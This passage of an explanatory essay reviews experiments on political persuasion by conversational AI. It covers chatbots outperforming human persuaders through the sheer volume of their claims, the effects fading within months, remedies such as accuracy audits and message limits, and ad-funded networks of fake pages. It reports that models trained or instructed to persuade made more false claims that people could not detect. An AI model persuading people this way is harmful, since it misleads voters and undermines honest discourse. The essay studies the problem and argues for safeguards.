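The most persuasive AI content in recent experiments is text that isn't disguised as anything else. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring messages to the individual and using bigger models mattered less. The more effective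 methods worked by making the models include more information, but they also made the models less accurate.

Hause Lin and David Rand, who both worked on that study, reported similar results with other colleagues in Nature in late 2025. During elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, participants talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations shifted preferences more than political video adverts typically do. The chatbots relied mainly on factual claims and evidence rather than psychological tricks, although some of the claims were wrong.

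*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders. The researchers, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, analysed 18,978 conversations, most of them about policy, with 6,923 people. The table shows how far each persuader moved people's agreement with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

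| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching from the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 |

The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Limiting the AI to human speed and length erased its advantage over the coached debaters. It also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion across 13 groups of conversations. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too.

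This is good evidence that volume matters, but it doesn't prove that claims are the cause. The limits changed speed, length and the number of claims at once, and the 89% describes a pattern across group averages. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which neither personalised messages nor conversations with a chatbot worked better than a single basic AI-written argument. These findings may be compatible, since a single message can contain a lot of information.

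Most of the effect wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of their participants rate the policies again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. In another experiment, people donated more of a £1 bonus to charity when the AI persuaded them than when professional fundraisers did, but neither effect was detectable in a new decision about four and a half months later.

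Conversations also reach fewer people than pictures. The policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid volunteers. Suppose a campaign got 100,000 people to talk to such a chatbot, and each still agreed 1.9 points more several months later. An image with 40 million views would need a lasting effect of only about 0.005 points per view to match that total. No one knows whether images have even that much effect, and no feasible experiment could detect it. Finding no effect from a single image is therefore weak evidence that many images together have no effect.

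### What could protect people from an argument

Lessons in spotting fakes teach people to look for signs that something isn't what it appears to be, such as a sixth finger or a missing camera record. An argument openly presented as AI-written has no such signs. It may contain only true statements, chosen to favour one side. If some of its statements are false, knowing that AI wrote them doesn't show which ones.

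People are also bad at judging those claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Reminding people to think about accuracy would probably do little here, because they couldn't judge the claims much better if they tried. Prebunking lessons about emotional manipulation also don't address the problem if the AI persuades with facts.

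Text is easier to check than a picture of a kitten because it contains names and numbers that a reader can look up. But the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. At half a minute per check, Ana would need more than 18 minutes to look them all up, which is longer than the typical conversation.

Checking is easier for the companies that build and deploy the models. Researchers checked 466,769 claims for accuracy in the 2025 experiments, so auditing at that scale is possible. Developers could test how accurate a model remains when instructed to persuade, since the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Platforms could limit the speed and length of political chatbots' messages, which made the AI about 4 points less persuasive in the experiments. Such a limit would also cut useful information, and participants felt they had learned less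 from the slower AI.

Audience building needs different remedies, because the problem lies with the page's owner rather than with any single post. Facebook already publishes some pages' name changes and their administrators' countries, but it disclosed locations for only 119 of the 500 Cambodia-linked pages. If that information appeared beside each post, readers could see that a "British" page is run from Vietnam and wouldn't have to judge the pictures themselves.

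Cutting off the networks' advertising income would require even less of viewers. Lavigne and colleagues found that public bodies and companies were unknowingly funding the networks through Google's advertising systems and other automated exchanges. An operator who earns nothing from clicks has little reason to post invented twins, rescued dogs or hostile stories about immigrants. Removing pages one at a time is slower because operators can easily create new ones. Meta deleted the pages that Full Fact reported, but the network that Lavigne and colleagues studied was creating and renaming pages in batches.
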